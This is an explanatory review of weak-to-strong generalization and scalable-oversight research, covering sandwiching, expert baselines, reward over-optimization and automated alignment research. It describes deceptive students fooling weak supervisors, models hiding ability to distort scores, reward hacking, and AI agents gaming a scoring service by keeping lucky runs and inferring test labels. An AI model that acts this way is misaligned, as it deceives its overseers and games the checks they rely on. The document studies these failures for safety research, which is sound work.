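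A reader raised another problem with preferences by asking what would happen if experts and non-experts disagreed about a moral question such as abortion. Neither group would necessarily be mistaken, so the experts' verdict could not serve as the correct answer. The reader who had made the contract argument replied that the values most important for avoiding disaster are ones that nearly everyone shares and rarely thinks to mention. For example, someone who asks for a fusion power plant probably also wants a design that nobody can easily turn into a bomb. If so, sandwiching could still test whether supervisors notice violations of shared values, but it would not be a suitable way to settle moral disputes.

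Eliezer Yudkowsky and Evan Hubinger, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), commented on a draft of the proposal. Yudkowsky was mainly concerned that people had no idea what GPT-3 was thinking. He preferred methods that would find its medical knowledge and make it use that knowledge, rather than shape its behavior from outside with training signals. Cotra was interested in such methods but unsure how to carry them out, and thought there was room for both kinds of work.

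Yudkowsky considered sandwiching a separate and potentially interesting project. People who are harder to fool can check whether a system has learned to deceive easily fooled supervisors. He added the conditions that researchers should not try too many times and that the system should not be too capable.

The number of attempts matters because researchers revise their technique after each expert verdict. Suppose they test 20 variations of a technique, each on its own 100 questions. If all 20 have a true accuracy of 75%, the luckiest will typically score about 83%. That apparent 8-point gain is nearly as large as the advantage over the best model-only method in 2022. Researchers can guard against this by saving some questions and experts for a single final test.

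Hubinger worried that people trying to make a model useful for a particular task would spend most of their effort on engineering that had little to do with alignment. He preferred to work directly on making models answer honestly. Cotra replied that usefulness was only a test of whether researchers had chosen a hard enough problem. She feared that a focus on honesty would lead them to correct errors that people could already detect, and Hubinger found this persuasive. In the post itself, Cotra also took seriously the objection that impressive demonstrations might attract more investment in scaling up AI, and it somewhat reduced her enthusiasm.

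### What happens when models surpass the experts?

The standard design requires experts who can judge the model's work reliably, and they are becoming harder to find. In the published version of *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) compared models with experts on two tasks. The first was to judge whether a solution, or a single sentence of it, was correct, and the second was to identify what was wrong with a flawed solution. For each subject with a human baseline on both tasks, the table shows the best model result on each task. The scores for judging correctness are F1 scores, which range from 0 to 1 and combine the share of items judged correct that really were correct with the share of correct items that the judge recognized.

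| Subject | Judging correctness: best model | Judging correctness: experts | Identifying the error: best model | Identifying the error: experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult medical questions | 0.94 | 0.55 | 80% | 34% |
| Arguments about computer programs | 0.97 | 0.89 | 77% | 60% |
| Law | 0.90 | 0.91 | 82% | 59% |
| Lojban | 0.90 | 0.92 | 87% | 87% |
| Surgery | 0.94 | 0.94 | 82% | 85% |

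The models matched or outperformed the experts on most of these measures. The newest models dated from spring 2025, so later ones have probably removed some of the experts' few remaining advantages. However, the medical baseline came from a single clinician, and several clinicians working together might have done better. The team also used a language model to decide whether an explanation of an error matched the expert's, which could have favored explanations written in a model's style.

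The second task addresses a shortcoming of the human studies above, which scored only final answers. A supervisor could get credit for rejecting a flawed solution even if the reason was bad, and might then fail on the next question. When the researchers selected arguments that reached the right verdict about a program through faulty reasoning, experts identified the actual problem only 26% of the time and the best model 40%.

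Experts' mistakes also make the check less reliable. To build the medical set, Recchia and colleagues had two clinicians answer each of 319 exam questions, most of which GPT-4 had gotten wrong. The clinicians could look things up and reported spending a median of 29 minutes on each question, yet each agreed with the answer key only 51% to 59% of the time. For 97 questions, neither clinician chose the official answer. The team excluded these questions from its tests because it was unclear whether the questions were too hard, the key was wrong, or British and American medical practice differed.

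If experts make mistakes, scoring models by the experts' verdicts can also favor the wrong model. Suppose experts are right on 90% of two-choice questions, and a better model is right on 95%, with mistakes unrelated to theirs. The model will agree with the experts on 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 86% of questions. A model that copies the experts, mistakes included, will score 100% even though it is right on only 90% of questions. The better model's score of 86% will make it look less accurate than the experts.

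Planting the errors is one way to keep the design working. For a set of graduate-level science questions, Recchia and colleagues asked specialists to write or revise wrong solutions so that a non-expert would find them convincing. The specialists knew where the first error was because they had put it there, so they did not have to be better than the model at finding errors. But Recchia and colleagues acknowledge that planted errors may differ from those a model makes by accident or hides on purpose. Planted errors also exclude any that no specialist would think of.

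Researchers do not need expert judges when they can grade answers with an answer key, a set of program tests or a proof checker. Today's experts could then take the non-experts' place. The clinicians in *FindTheFlaws* would have been suitable participants, since they often disagreed with the key even after research. Recruiting such experts would be closer to the real problem than recruiting people who have never studied medicine, but it would work only on questions that someone or something can grade.

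For tasks without such a check, Cotra suggested extrapolating. If a technique worked without expert help in several subjects and for people at several levels of ability, she saw no particular reason why it should stop working when the model became slightly better than the best humans. Yudkowsky objected that a technique might depend on conditions that held in the experiment, and said researchers should state those conditions explicitly. For example, the model might have been unable to understand human psychology in detail, been only lightly optimized, or faced the same kinds of situations in training and testing.

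Researchers can test part of Cotra's suggestion before models surpass everyone. They could give the same technique to laypeople, medical students and clinicians, and measure how many of a model's errors each group catches and how many of its correct answers each group rejects. If the technique helped only people who already knew the subject well, there would be little reason to expect it to work when the model knows more than all of them.

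## Do the results hold for models that deceive or are trained further?

When people questioned GPT-3.5 in the conversation study, they failed to correct most of its wrong answers, although nothing suggests that the model was hiding its errors. A model that deliberately misled people could do so on the questions they are least able to judge. Burns and colleagues set this possibility aside by assuming that base models do not deceive. Their plan also assumes that elicited concepts can withstand enough optimization, and that concepts such as honesty are natural to the model. A typical weak-to-strong experiment tests none of these assumptions, because it ends with an accuracy score on a fixed set of questions.

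### Why a deceptive student could pass the test

A student model's test score predicts its accuracy on other questions only if it answers them the same way. An honest student that gets 95% of the test questions right will probably do about as well on similar questions, but a deceptive one could get the same score and then answer falsely whenever it recognizes a question that nobody can check. More test questions would help only if the student could not tell them apart from the uncheckable ones. One advantage of weak-to-strong experiments is that the researchers have correct answers that the weak supervisor lacks, so they can catch a student that misleads only the supervisor.

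A student that hides some of its ability would also distort the PGR. Suppose the supervisor is 60% accurate and the large model could reach 95% but scores only 80%, whether it trains on weak labels or correct ones. The measured PGR is (80 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 1, which looks like perfect recovery. With the model's full ability of 95% as the ceiling, the PGR would be (80 − 60) / (95 − 60), or about 0.57.

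The assumption of no deception covers only base models. Under the plan, developers would elicit a base model's abilities and use them to build an aligned model, which might have its own goals. The assumption therefore does not apply to a student that has already been through extensive reinforcement learning.

Jan Leike, a co-author of the 2023 study, wrote in *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight* that using the method on tasks people cannot evaluate requires a "leap of faith on generalization." He expected superhuman models to understand when people were taking that leap, which would make it a natural time for the models to turn on them. He preferred uses that avoid the leap, such as training a model with scalable oversight and then checking the result with a weak-to-strong reward model.

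Leike also proposed combining many consistency checks. Developers could rephrase a question, break it into parts, compare the answer with one from a copy trained on human labels, and look for evidence in the model's internal workings. A model that passes every check is either truthful or an extremely consistent liar. Each new check makes lying successfully harder, and the aim is to make it too hard for even the best models. Developers would then need a good estimate of how well their models can lie, and a deceptive model might hide that ability too.

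### Errors that the supervisor cannot see

*Super(ficial)-alignment* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) reports an early experiment on where a student model's errors fall. The researchers trained weak models, the smallest from the GPT-2 series, to judge which of two responses was more harmless. The weak models labeled 4,000 pairs of responses, and stronger models, the students, trained on those labels. The researchers then repeated the students' training with a second goal that conflicted with harmlessness. In one version, they rewarded the student for choosing the harmful response whenever it already leaned that way. In a more realistic version, they also trained it on examples of helpful responses.

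The second goal made some of the student's previously correct answers wrong. If the student gave way first on pairs it was unsure about, the damage would be limited. Yang and colleagues instead counted the losses on pairs that the strong model knew and the weak model did not:

deception score = new errors on pairs known only to the strong model / all new errors

A model "knows" a pair here if, after training on correct labels, it assigns the right response a probability of at least 75%. If the second goal causes 200 new errors and 80 of them fall in the supervisor's blind spot, the score is 0.4.

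In reward modeling, the scores were around 0.2 or higher, and some exceeded 0.5 when the smallest GPT-2 model was the supervisor. They rose with the student's capability and fell with the supervisor's. The same pattern appeared when the student was trained only on which response was preferred, without the supervisor's confidence. A stronger student has more knowledge, so more pairs fall in the blind spot, but the scores rose faster than the share of such pairs. Training only on labels that were both correct and confident did not lower the scores, but they fell somewhat when the weak model supervised an intermediate model, which then supervised the strong one.

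Yang and colleagues conclude that stronger students are more prone to deceive, but the pattern could arise without deception. The supervisor's labels are hesitant or wrong in its blind spot, so they do little to reinforce the student's correct answers there, and a conflicting goal could overturn those answers first. Filtering the labels would not prevent this, because the student would then get no training on the pairs its supervisor found difficult. The researchers also supplied the conflicting goal themselves. When they left it out and compared students with the strong ceiling, they found a similar pattern but called it ambiguous, since wrong weak labels could have caused it.

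The experiment is therefore weak evidence about motives and better evidence about where errors cluster. This clustering is still a problem for oversight, because a supervisor will miss an error in its blind spot whether or not the student put it there deliberately.

### Blind spots in four training pipelines

In April 2026, Osooli, Batool and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, measured blind-spot errors without adding a conflicting goal. For each pair of responses, they calculated a confidence score between 0 and 1 from how probable the model found each response. A score near 1 means that the model strongly favors the response people preferred, and a score near 0 means that it strongly favors the other one. Their metric is the share of the strong model's errors for which

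strong model's score < 0.25 and 0.25 < weak model's score < 0.75

The strong model is then confidently wrong while the weak model is unsure. The metric requires people's preferences as ground truth but doesn't require a strong ceiling.

The researchers trained the weak model by finetuning it on responses people preferred or by RLHF, then had it label new pairs of responses. They trained the strong model by finetuning it on the responses the weak model preferred or by reinforcement learning against a reward model trained on the weak model's preferences. The table shows the share of the strong model's errors that fell in the blind spot on two datasets about harmless and helpful responses.

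| Weak model's training | Strong model's training | PKU-SafeRLHF | HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finetuning | Finetuning | 0.2% | 2.3% |
| Finetuning | Reinforcement learning | 1.9% | 16.2% |
| RLHF | Finetuning | 0.6% | 4.0% |
| RLHF | Reinforcement learning | 45.7% | 7.3% |

Reinforcement learning led to a larger share than finetuning did on both datasets and with both kinds of weak model. The weak model's training mattered too, but not consistently. Among the strong models trained by reinforcement learning, the one with an RLHF-trained supervisor did worse on the first dataset and better on the second. Osooli and colleagues suggest that a weak model's training changes where it is unsure, and therefore where its blind spots are.

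The share correlated most closely with how widely the strong model's scores varied (rank correlation 0.93, or 0.89 without the most extreme case). They propose this variation as a possible early warning. However, part of the correlation may follow from the definition, because a model whose scores all stay near 0.5 cannot be confidently wrong. The least variable model had a standard deviation of about 0.12, so if its scores centered on 0.5, a score below 0.25 would be more than two standard deviations away.

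Osooli and colleagues call these errors deception, but a model can be confidently wrong without intent to mislead. The percentages are shares of errors, not of all answers. If a model got 10% of pairs wrong and 45.7% of those errors were in the blind spot, blind-spot errors would make up about 4.6% of its answers. The researchers treat the correlations as exploratory because they come from eight settings, all using Llama models.

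### Why an accurate reward model may fail in training

The increase under reinforcement learning is relevant to the assumption about optimization. A reward model is tested on responses collected beforehand. During reinforcement learning, the model being trained, called the policy, writes new responses and is updated to get higher scores from the reward model. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) names the resulting shift in the data as a central concern in RLHF. The responses shift toward whatever the reward model overrates.

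Suppose a reward model ranks responses perfectly except for one flaw. One ordinary response in 1,000 is bad but contains something that earns it the highest score. On a normal test set, the flaw would hardly affect accuracy. But suppose developers generate several responses to each request and keep the one with the highest score:

| Responses to choose from | Chance of keeping a bad response because of the flaw |
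|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% |

Reinforcement learning can be worse, because the policy can learn to produce a feature the reward model overrates every time. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to apologies. The policy kept apologizing until training collapsed.

In milder cases, the score keeps rising while the quality of the responses levels off and then declines. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls this reward over-optimization. In 2023, Gao, Schulman and Hilton judged quality with a better reward model. They found that optimizing against an imperfect reward model eventually made responses worse by that standard, both in reinforcement learning and when they kept the highest-scoring of several responses.

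A common safeguard is to subtract a penalty from the reward:

adjusted reward = reward − β · log(π(y) / π₀(y))

Here π(y) is the probability that the policy gives to response y, π₀(y) is that probability before reinforcement learning, and β sets the strength of the penalty. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the penalty prevents extreme over-optimization by keeping the policy's responses similar to those the reward model was trained on.

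The safeguard is harder to use on a superhuman model. The best solutions may be very different from anything in the reward model's training data, and a strong penalty would keep the policy away from them. Developers also have to decide how strong to make the penalty and when to stop training. Today they can collect new human judgments of the policy's responses, but this would not work if people could no longer tell when quality had begun to fall.

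### What happens to weak-to-strong reward models?

Burns and colleagues asked whether developers could do reinforcement learning with a reward model that had learned well from weak labels. Leike noted that many of his ideas for combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight depend on such reward models. He added that his team had not yet studied how robust these models are to optimization.

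A less demanding test is to try a reward model on unfamiliar data. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, trained weak-to-strong reward models on one preference dataset and tested them on others of the same broad kind. For example, they trained on one set of helpfulness judgments and tested on two others with different requests, response styles and annotation rules. They used Llama and Qwen models, with supervisors of one to two billion parameters and students of eight billion.

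Gains on the original dataset often did not carry over to others. With plain finetuning, one Qwen student outperformed its supervisor by 1.48 percentage points on its training dataset, but by only 0.52 points on another about harmlessness. A student trained with a confidence-based method had a PGR of 1,537.5% on its training dataset but did slightly worse than its supervisor on a different one. The PGR is so high because the supervisor and ceiling were almost equally good. A gain of 1.23 points divided by a gap of 0.08 points would produce it.

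Le and colleagues suspect that training on weak labels shifts the student's internal representations toward features specific to one dataset. To counter this, they penalize the student when its representations of responses differ too much from those of a frozen copy of the original model. This method was best or tied for best in 41 of 60 comparisons. However, one Qwen student trained this way beat its supervisor on the original dataset and a second one but was 2.61 points worse on a third.

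These datasets were new to the reward models, but nobody had searched them for responses that the models would overrate. Reinforcement learning searches for such responses. A reward model that fails on ordinary new data is therefore a poor candidate for optimization, but success on that data doesn't guarantee accurate ratings during optimization.

Osooli and colleagues come closer, since their pipelines included reinforcement learning against a reward model trained on weak labels. But they evaluated the resulting policies on fixed pairs of responses, so we don't know whether the policies' own responses got better or worse as their reward increased.

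The most encouraging result comes from Wen and colleagues, who trained two assistants by reinforcement learning. A separate reward model scored the two about equally on average. One was trained without human labels, using a reward model built from 5,000 comparisons that a base model had labeled, and it learned faster than the other. If this assistant had mainly been exploiting flaws peculiar to its own reward model, the separate one should have given it much lower scores. However, two learned reward models can share a flaw, and no weak supervisor labeled the training data.

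A more direct experiment would compare two reward models that are equally accurate on a fixed test set, one trained on weak labels and the other on correct labels. It would train copies of the same policy against each and track the true quality of their output, for instance by running full test suites on the programs they write. If quality began to fall earlier with the reward model trained on weak labels, that model would be less useful for training than its accuracy suggested.

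### Is honesty a natural concept for a model?

Optimization would be less of a problem if the student had learned exactly the intended concept. Burns and colleagues define honesty as reporting what the model believes to be true, even if that belief is wrong. They assume that a superhuman model has some concept like this, that it extends to matters people do not understand, and that training can elicit it.

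One reason for optimism is that models need many of the relevant concepts for their ordinary tasks. A model that can write complicated code should also represent internally whether the code does what the user asked. Burns and colleagues also cite John Wentworth's 2020 hypothesis that neural networks tend to develop "natural abstractions" that are easier to elicit.

The results on unsupervised elicitation support this view for some familiar concepts. The method searches for labels that maximize

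U = α · Σ log P(label | question, all other labels) − number of contradictions

The sum is high when the model can easily predict each label from the others, which should happen if the labels all express a single concept that the model has. For the method to find the truth without learning from correct answers, truth must be among the concepts most coherent to the model. On mathematical solutions, the method matched training on correct labels. On a test of common misconceptions, it did about as well as training on correct labels with a 70-billion-parameter model, but moderately worse with an 8-billion-parameter one.

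*Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) reports something similar for moral judgments. The researchers used the method to label 4,000 examples, then extended the labels to the rest of their data with a reward model. The final reward model was 71.3% to 75.4% accurate, close to one trained on human labels. That suggests the concept is fairly natural to the model, but the reward model was still wrong on roughly a quarter of the judgments, which would give a policy many errors to exploit.

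The main difficulty is that concepts other than truth can also be coherent. One is "what a well-informed person would say", which agrees with the truth on every question such a person can answer. The test of misconceptions separates truth from popular belief, but not from expert belief. A model could also fall between honesty and systematic deception, giving plausible, consistent answers that are often wrong, and consistency checks might not distinguish it from a more accurate model.

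To predict text, a model uses learned information about grammar, word meanings and tone. Suppose people can check its answers about grammar and meaning but not about tone. After training on the first two, the model might also report its information about tone accurately, since this only extends a pattern it has already partly learned. The optimistic case is that accurate reporting will generalize to superhuman knowledge in the same way. But knowledge that no person has ever put into words may be much further from the training examples.

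A forum post from November 2025 is pessimistic about that larger step. If weak labels work by directing the student toward the closest thing in its pretraining data, they can elicit at most roughly the best human behavior found there. Going further would depend on the neural network's inductive biases, which may not resemble how humans generalize. Canavan and colleagues also found that an irrelevant opinion in a prompt can lead elicitation methods away from the truth, which counts against assuming that honesty will be the most natural concept available. The plan relies on concepts being natural even in cases where people cannot apply them reliably, but the evidence supports naturalness only for concepts that people already apply reliably.

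### Do the experiments concern alignment or only capability?

Some critics doubt that these experiments are about alignment. In the forum discussion of the 2023 study, one reader objected that the researchers had only found a way to train a strong model when good data were scarce, and had measured only its capabilities. Improved accuracy at classifying film reviews does not show that a student model is aligned.

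Later experiments use subjects closer to safety. *A Pilot Study of Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Safety, Toxicity, and Legal Reasoning* (Ye, 2025) found that the effect was widespread in all three areas. But testing these subjects does not settle the dispute, because a model that accurately recognizes toxic text can still produce it.

In January 2025, a critic wrote that Burns and colleagues had made what the critic considered a category mistake. They introduced weak-to-strong generalization as an analogy for people supervising superhuman models, which makes it a model of the oversight problem, but their appendix listed it among the techniques that might solve that problem. The critic asked what a weak-to-strong technique consists of. One reply was that the term describes a phenomenon and the research on it. A full technique would also have to specify how people demonstrate what they want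 and how the student model uses those demonstrations.

*scalable oversight and weak to strong generalization* treats weak-to-strong generalization as a technique for making the model generalize correctly from imperfect labels, perhaps by changing the training objective. By this definition, the confidence loss is a weak-to-strong technique, but simply hoping that a model will generalize well is not.

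Another forum reader questioned the need for weak labels, arguing that if people cannot tell which of two incomprehensible actions is better, their preferences will be close to random and developers should stop collecting them. Developers could instead train a model to follow instructions on a wide range of tasks that people can judge, then tell it to do a good job and not hurt anyone. The reader thought the model would probably learn to do what it was told, since it would be strange for it to learn to follow instructions only until a task required superhuman intelligence. The reader conceded that a deceptive model might do this, but thought every technique under discussion would then be equally useless.

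This proposal still depends on generalization from tasks people can judge to tasks they cannot. Burns and colleagues list instruction following alongside honesty, safety and code security as abilities they hope to elicit. If a superhuman model says it followed an instruction, people need a way to get an honest answer about whether it did. Leike says the purpose of the method is to get true answers to questions people cannot answer themselves. Better elicitation makes a model more capable in practice, and people also need it to oversee the model through its own answers.

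The objection identifies a baseline that experiments should include. Wen and colleagues tested this baseline by putting the questions directly to commercial chat models already trained extensively on human feedback. Their elicitation method did much better on all three benchmarks, so the chat models' training had not brought out everything a base model could contribute. Newer models may follow instructions well enough to close the gap, but researchers would have to repeat the comparison to find out.

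Whether recovering the gap between a student and its strong ceiling counts as alignment work depends partly on the definition. It does under Bowman and colleagues' narrow definition of misalignment. But some people use the word to refer to a model's goals, and performance gap recovered (PGR) gives little evidence about those.

The January 2025 critic also asked why anyone would use a weak model's labels if the strong model is not deceptive, since the strong model could produce better ones. Unsupervised elicitation roughly does use the strong model's own labels for questions such as whether a proof is correct. The best reason to keep a weak supervisor is that it stands in for people, who can also use labels to convey their preferences, as with the hidden preference for poems about the sun.

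## Do methods that score well in these experiments work elsewhere?

Researchers also use weak-to-strong experiments to search for better training methods. The experiments could be useful for this even if they didn't predict a method's exact score on a superhuman model, as long as the method that did best in them also did best on that model. But the ranking of methods has often changed when researchers switched to another task, larger models, or data unlike the supervisor's training data.

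### Different methods for different tasks

In 2023, Burns and colleagues improved on plain finetuning in all three of their settings, but no single method worked consistently in every setting. The confidence loss worked best on the language tasks, bootstrapping on chess, and generative finetuning on reward modeling.

Bootstrapping replaces one large step in capability with several small ones. A small model labels examples for a somewhat larger model, which then labels new examples for an even larger one, and so on up to the strong student. Alignment researchers had already proposed a similar process, in which people would align a slightly superhuman model and use it to help align the next one. The chess experiment used two intermediate models and 50,000 new puzzles at each step.

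The method looked promising for chess because plain finetuning sometimes recovered over 40% of a narrow gap but almost nothing of a wide one. Suppose a small supervisor solves 20% of the puzzles, while a medium model could solve 50% with correct labels and a large model 80%. If plain finetuning recovers 5% of a wide gap, the large model reaches only 20 + 0.05 × 60 = 23% when trained directly on the supervisor's labels. If finetuning recovers 40% when the models are close in size, the medium model reaches 20 + 0.4 × 30 = 32%, and the large model, trained on the medium model's labels, reaches 32 + 0.4 × 48 = 51%. This assumes the medium model's labels are as useful as any other supervisor's, although it has inherited some of the small model's errors.

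Bootstrapping raised the PGR on chess, especially for larger students. In preliminary tests, it helped only slightly on the language tasks and not at all on reward modeling. Burns and colleagues found this unsurprising, since a wider gap had not lowered the PGR on those tasks. Before using the method, a developer would want to know whether the real task is more like chess or reward modeling. The obvious way to find out is to measure the PGR for narrow and wide gaps, but that requires correct labels.

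Filtering has a similar problem. The team tried training students on only the 5% to 20% of examples in each class where the supervisor was most confident. This helped when the weak labels were very bad, about 60% accurate, but not once they were 70% to 80% accurate. Supervisors who don't know their own accuracy can't tell whether they should filter. The team also tried rewarding students for answering rephrased questions consistently and, separately, averaging each student's weights over the course of training. Neither helped, but the team had not tuned every method carefully, so these results don't rule the methods out.

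### Choosing a method with the answers in hand

In the 2023 experiments, the strong students never trained on correct labels, but the researchers repeatedly used correct labels to decide which methods to keep. This risks choosing methods that work well on the test data but poorly elsewhere. The researchers reduced this risk by holding out GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks. They also tuned the methods' settings only on smaller models and eight datasets.

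The confidence loss worked well on GPT-4, which shows that a method can carry over to a larger model and to other language tasks. However, the held-out tasks were similar in kind to the development tasks, for which researchers needed correct labels. People supervising a superhuman model would have no correctly labeled tasks at the level of difficulty that concerns them.

Suppose method A recovers 80% of the gap on half of all tasks and 20% on the rest, while method B does the reverse. Researchers with correct labels will pick the better method for each task and report 80% every time. Supervisors who cannot tell which kind of task they have will recover 50% on average, and only 20% when they choose wrongly. The reported 80% therefore depends on having correct labels, even though no student was trained on them.

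Burns and colleagues suggested signs of good generalization that supervisors could look for without ground truth. The student should disagree with the supervisor when the supervisor is wrong, give consistent answers, and require little change to reach the intended behavior. Supervisors can measure consistency, the amount of change, and how often the student disagrees with them, but without ground truth they can't tell whether it disagrees when they are wrong. A student might pass all the measurable tests even if it has learned the wrong concept, such as political stance, which most methods followed when Canavan and colleagues asked about factual correctness.

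### EleutherAI's attempts to improve the methods

EleutherAI, a research group that works with open models, repeated the basic experiment on 25 datasets, most of them from the 2023 study. The supervisor was a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, and the student was a Llama model with eight billion. The student consistently outperformed its supervisor on 21 of the datasets, and all the models were nearly perfect on the other four.

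The team then tried to increase the effect in several ways:

- **Relabeling by the student.** The trained student relabeled the training data, and a fresh copy of the model trained on the new labels. The team did this twice.
- **Changes to the training objective.** The team tried the confidence loss, a related penalty on uncertainty, and a version that trained only on examples the student was unsure about.
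- **Simple classifiers.** The team fitted classifiers to the strong model's internal activations, using the weak labels. It used their predictions directly, replaced the weak labels with them, or removed the examples where the two disagreed most.

None of these methods consistently improved the results. The classifiers sometimes outperformed the ordinary student but did badly on many datasets. Relabeling by the student also has a theoretical weakness. After many rounds, the student might end up with whatever concept is most salient to it, even if that concept is unrelated to the task.

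The confidence loss came closest to success, beating plain training on 16 of the 21 datasets, but the improvements were so uneven that the team's statistical tests could not rule out chance. EleutherAI noted that the confidence loss also had little effect at roughly this scale in the 2023 study, and helped much more with larger models. The two studies are therefore compatible, but a researcher who could afford only the smaller models would have had little reason to choose the method that later worked best with GPT-4.

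The team suggested that plain training may already bring out nearly everything the student knows about these tasks. If so, the rest of the gap would mainly be what the ceiling model learns from correct labels, and no elicitation method could close it. Alternatively, the team may not have tried the right methods.

EleutherAI concluded that people supervising superhuman models would need something like a validation set, a collection of questions for checking whether a method has worked. The answers would have to be more reliable than ordinary human judgments. Scalable oversight might provide some of these answers, but then the choice of a weak-to-strong method would depend on how well the oversight worked.

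### How nine AI agents raised the score

Anthropic's April 2026 study was a much larger search for methods. Nine Claude agents raised the PGR on chat preferences from 0.23, the result of human tuning, to 0.97, using small Qwen models as supervisor and student. Wen and colleagues let the agents invent methods, train models, and share findings and code. The agents had no access to the correct labels, but they could submit predictions to a scoring service as often as they liked.

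Some of the test data came from a different source than the training data. The agents worked for a combined 800 hours and cost about $18,000. They were free to create new methods, while the two human researchers adjusted existing ones, so the comparison involved more than tuning. Each agent started with a different, deliberately vague suggestion about where to look. In a separate run without these suggestions, the agents soon converged on similar ideas and reached a little under three times the human result.

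Many of the agents' methods combined the supervisor's labels with evidence from the student. One method, with a PGR of 0.93, searched the student's activations, without using labels, for a direction that might separate better responses from worse ones. It gave more weight to examples where this direction matched the supervisor's label. It then adjusted the student so that its judgments were confident and stayed the same when the two responses were swapped.

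Another method, with a PGR of 0.78, treated the supervisor's labels as noisy evidence. The strong model first compared the two responses under several prompts, before any training. The method then estimated how reliable the supervisor was on each example and combined the two sources by Bayes' rule. Suppose the strong model gives response A a 70% chance of being better, while the supervisor, who is right 60% of the time on such examples, prefers B. The corrected probability that A is better is

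(0.7 × 0.4) / (0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6) = 0.28 / 0.46 ≈ 61%

The student therefore trains toward A, despite the supervisor's label. After training, the method replaces the original predictions in the calculation with the student's and repeats the process.

### From chat to mathematics and code

The researchers then tried two of the agents' best methods on tasks that had played no part in the search. The tasks were checking solutions to mathematical problems and checking computer programs. They could adjust a method's settings for the new task but could not add or remove components.

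According to Anthropic, the most effective method reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, which was still about double the human-tuned baseline. The second method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made results worse on code. Wen and colleagues traced this failure to the method's heavy reliance on the strong model's predictions before training, which were much less accurate for code than for mathematics.

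These results make it unlikely that the best method succeeded on chat by luck alone. The chat score was a poor predictor for the second method, which did well on one new task and failed on another. All three tasks used the same pair of models, so they tested transfer across subjects but not across model scales.

### Which method failed on Claude Sonnet 4?

To test whether the agents' methods work at a larger scale, Anthropic tried one on Claude Sonnet 4, using its production training system and a dataset of helpfulness preferences. The method did not produce a statistically significant improvement.

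Anthropic's public summary calls this the agents' most effective method, as does The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*. But Anthropic's technical report, by Wen and colleagues, identifies it as the method based on Bayes' rule, which had a PGR of 0.78 on chat. The technical report is more specific and is probably right. If so, the trial provides no direct evidence about the method that reached 0.97, and neither Anthropic account reports a test of that method on a production model.

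According to the technical report, the best configuration gained half a point on held-out data, which was within the range of random variation. The report's likely explanation is that when researchers asked the strong model to choose between responses A and B, its preferences were too weak to correct many labels. In the example above, if the strong model had given A only a 52% chance of being better, the corrected probability would have been 42%, and the student would still have trained toward the supervisor's choice of B.

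Anthropic thinks the failure may reflect the limits of an early trial rather than a fundamental problem. The researchers tested only one idea, and they measured the model's preferences only through its immediate choice of a letter. Letting the model reason before choosing, or comparing the probabilities it assigned to each full response, might have produced stronger preferences. But Anthropic also acknowledges that the agents tend to exploit opportunities specific to the models and datasets they work with, so the agents' methods might not work elsewhere.

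Both explanations could be true. The failure on Sonnet 4 resembles the second method's failure on code, since in both cases the strong model's initial predictions were not good enough for the method. Better questions might have fixed this for Sonnet 4, whereas on code the strong model may have known less. The result is weak evidence that such methods cannot work on production models, but it shows that a high PGR with small models is not enough reason to expect them to work there.

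The best method might also depend on model size. Wen and colleagues report that ideas based on reinforcement learning or on examples in the prompt mostly failed with their small models, which lacked the necessary abilities, but might work with larger ones. Researchers who search for methods using small models could therefore discard the ones that developers would later need.

### When agents optimize the score

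The agents also found ways to raise the PGR without solving the problem. Some exploited patterns in the data. In mathematics, for example, the most common answer was usually correct, so an agent could ignore the supervisor. Others exploited the scoring service by keeping lucky training runs or inferring test labels from changes in the score. On code, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. The researchers detected and disqualified these entries, but they had not predicted any of the tricks. The agents found new ones after the researchers added safeguards. Limiting submissions stopped abuse of the scoring service only when agents were allowed around ten over hundreds of hours of work.

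PGR is vulnerable to this because it measures only the accuracy of the final predictions, not their source. Suppose the supervisor is 60% accurate and the ceiling is 90%. A rule that accepts the most common answer and is right 90% of the time has a PGR of 1, although it uses neither the weak labels nor any hidden knowledge in the strong model. The rule would also be useless on problems that most attempts get wrong, which are where people most need help from a superhuman model.

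Testing on data from a different source did not reliably expose these shortcuts. In mathematics and code, methods that exploited patterns in the data also worked on the separate test sets, which came from other competitions or contained harder questions. The researchers therefore recommend searching for methods on several subjects at once and then testing them on entirely new datasets.

People can game a benchmark too, usually without meaning to. Researchers who try many variations and publish the best one are also optimizing the score, but more slowly. The agents did hundreds of hours of this searching within days, which made the weaknesses of the measure easier to see.

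### Does it help to optimize several benchmarks?

In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested the advice to use several benchmarks by applying it to a different kind of problem (*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*). Their agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, looked for ways to reduce ten kinds of bad behavior in small models, including deception and following malicious instructions hidden in a document. There was no weak supervisor, but the agents again developed methods by optimizing scores.

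Optimizing for a single benchmark gave unreliable results. One method for resisting hidden instructions closed 70.9% of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score on the benchmark it was optimized for. On three related benchmarks that the agents had not optimized for, it closed 69.4%, 2.0% and −11.9% of the gap; the negative figure means the model got worse. The team saw no way to predict such differences before running the experiment.

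In the main experiments, the agents optimized for three to five benchmarks for each kind of behavior and ranked methods by the geometric mean of their improvements. The team set a method's score to zero if any benchmark did not improve. For all ten kinds of behavior, the top method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Selected methods still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

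A similar measure would be useful in weak-to-strong experiments. For the agents' best method in the April study, the geometric mean across chat, mathematics and code is

(0.97 × 0.94 × 0.47)^(1/3) ≈ 0.75

The second method would score zero because it failed on code. A developer who needed a method for an unknown task would learn more from these numbers than from the chat results.

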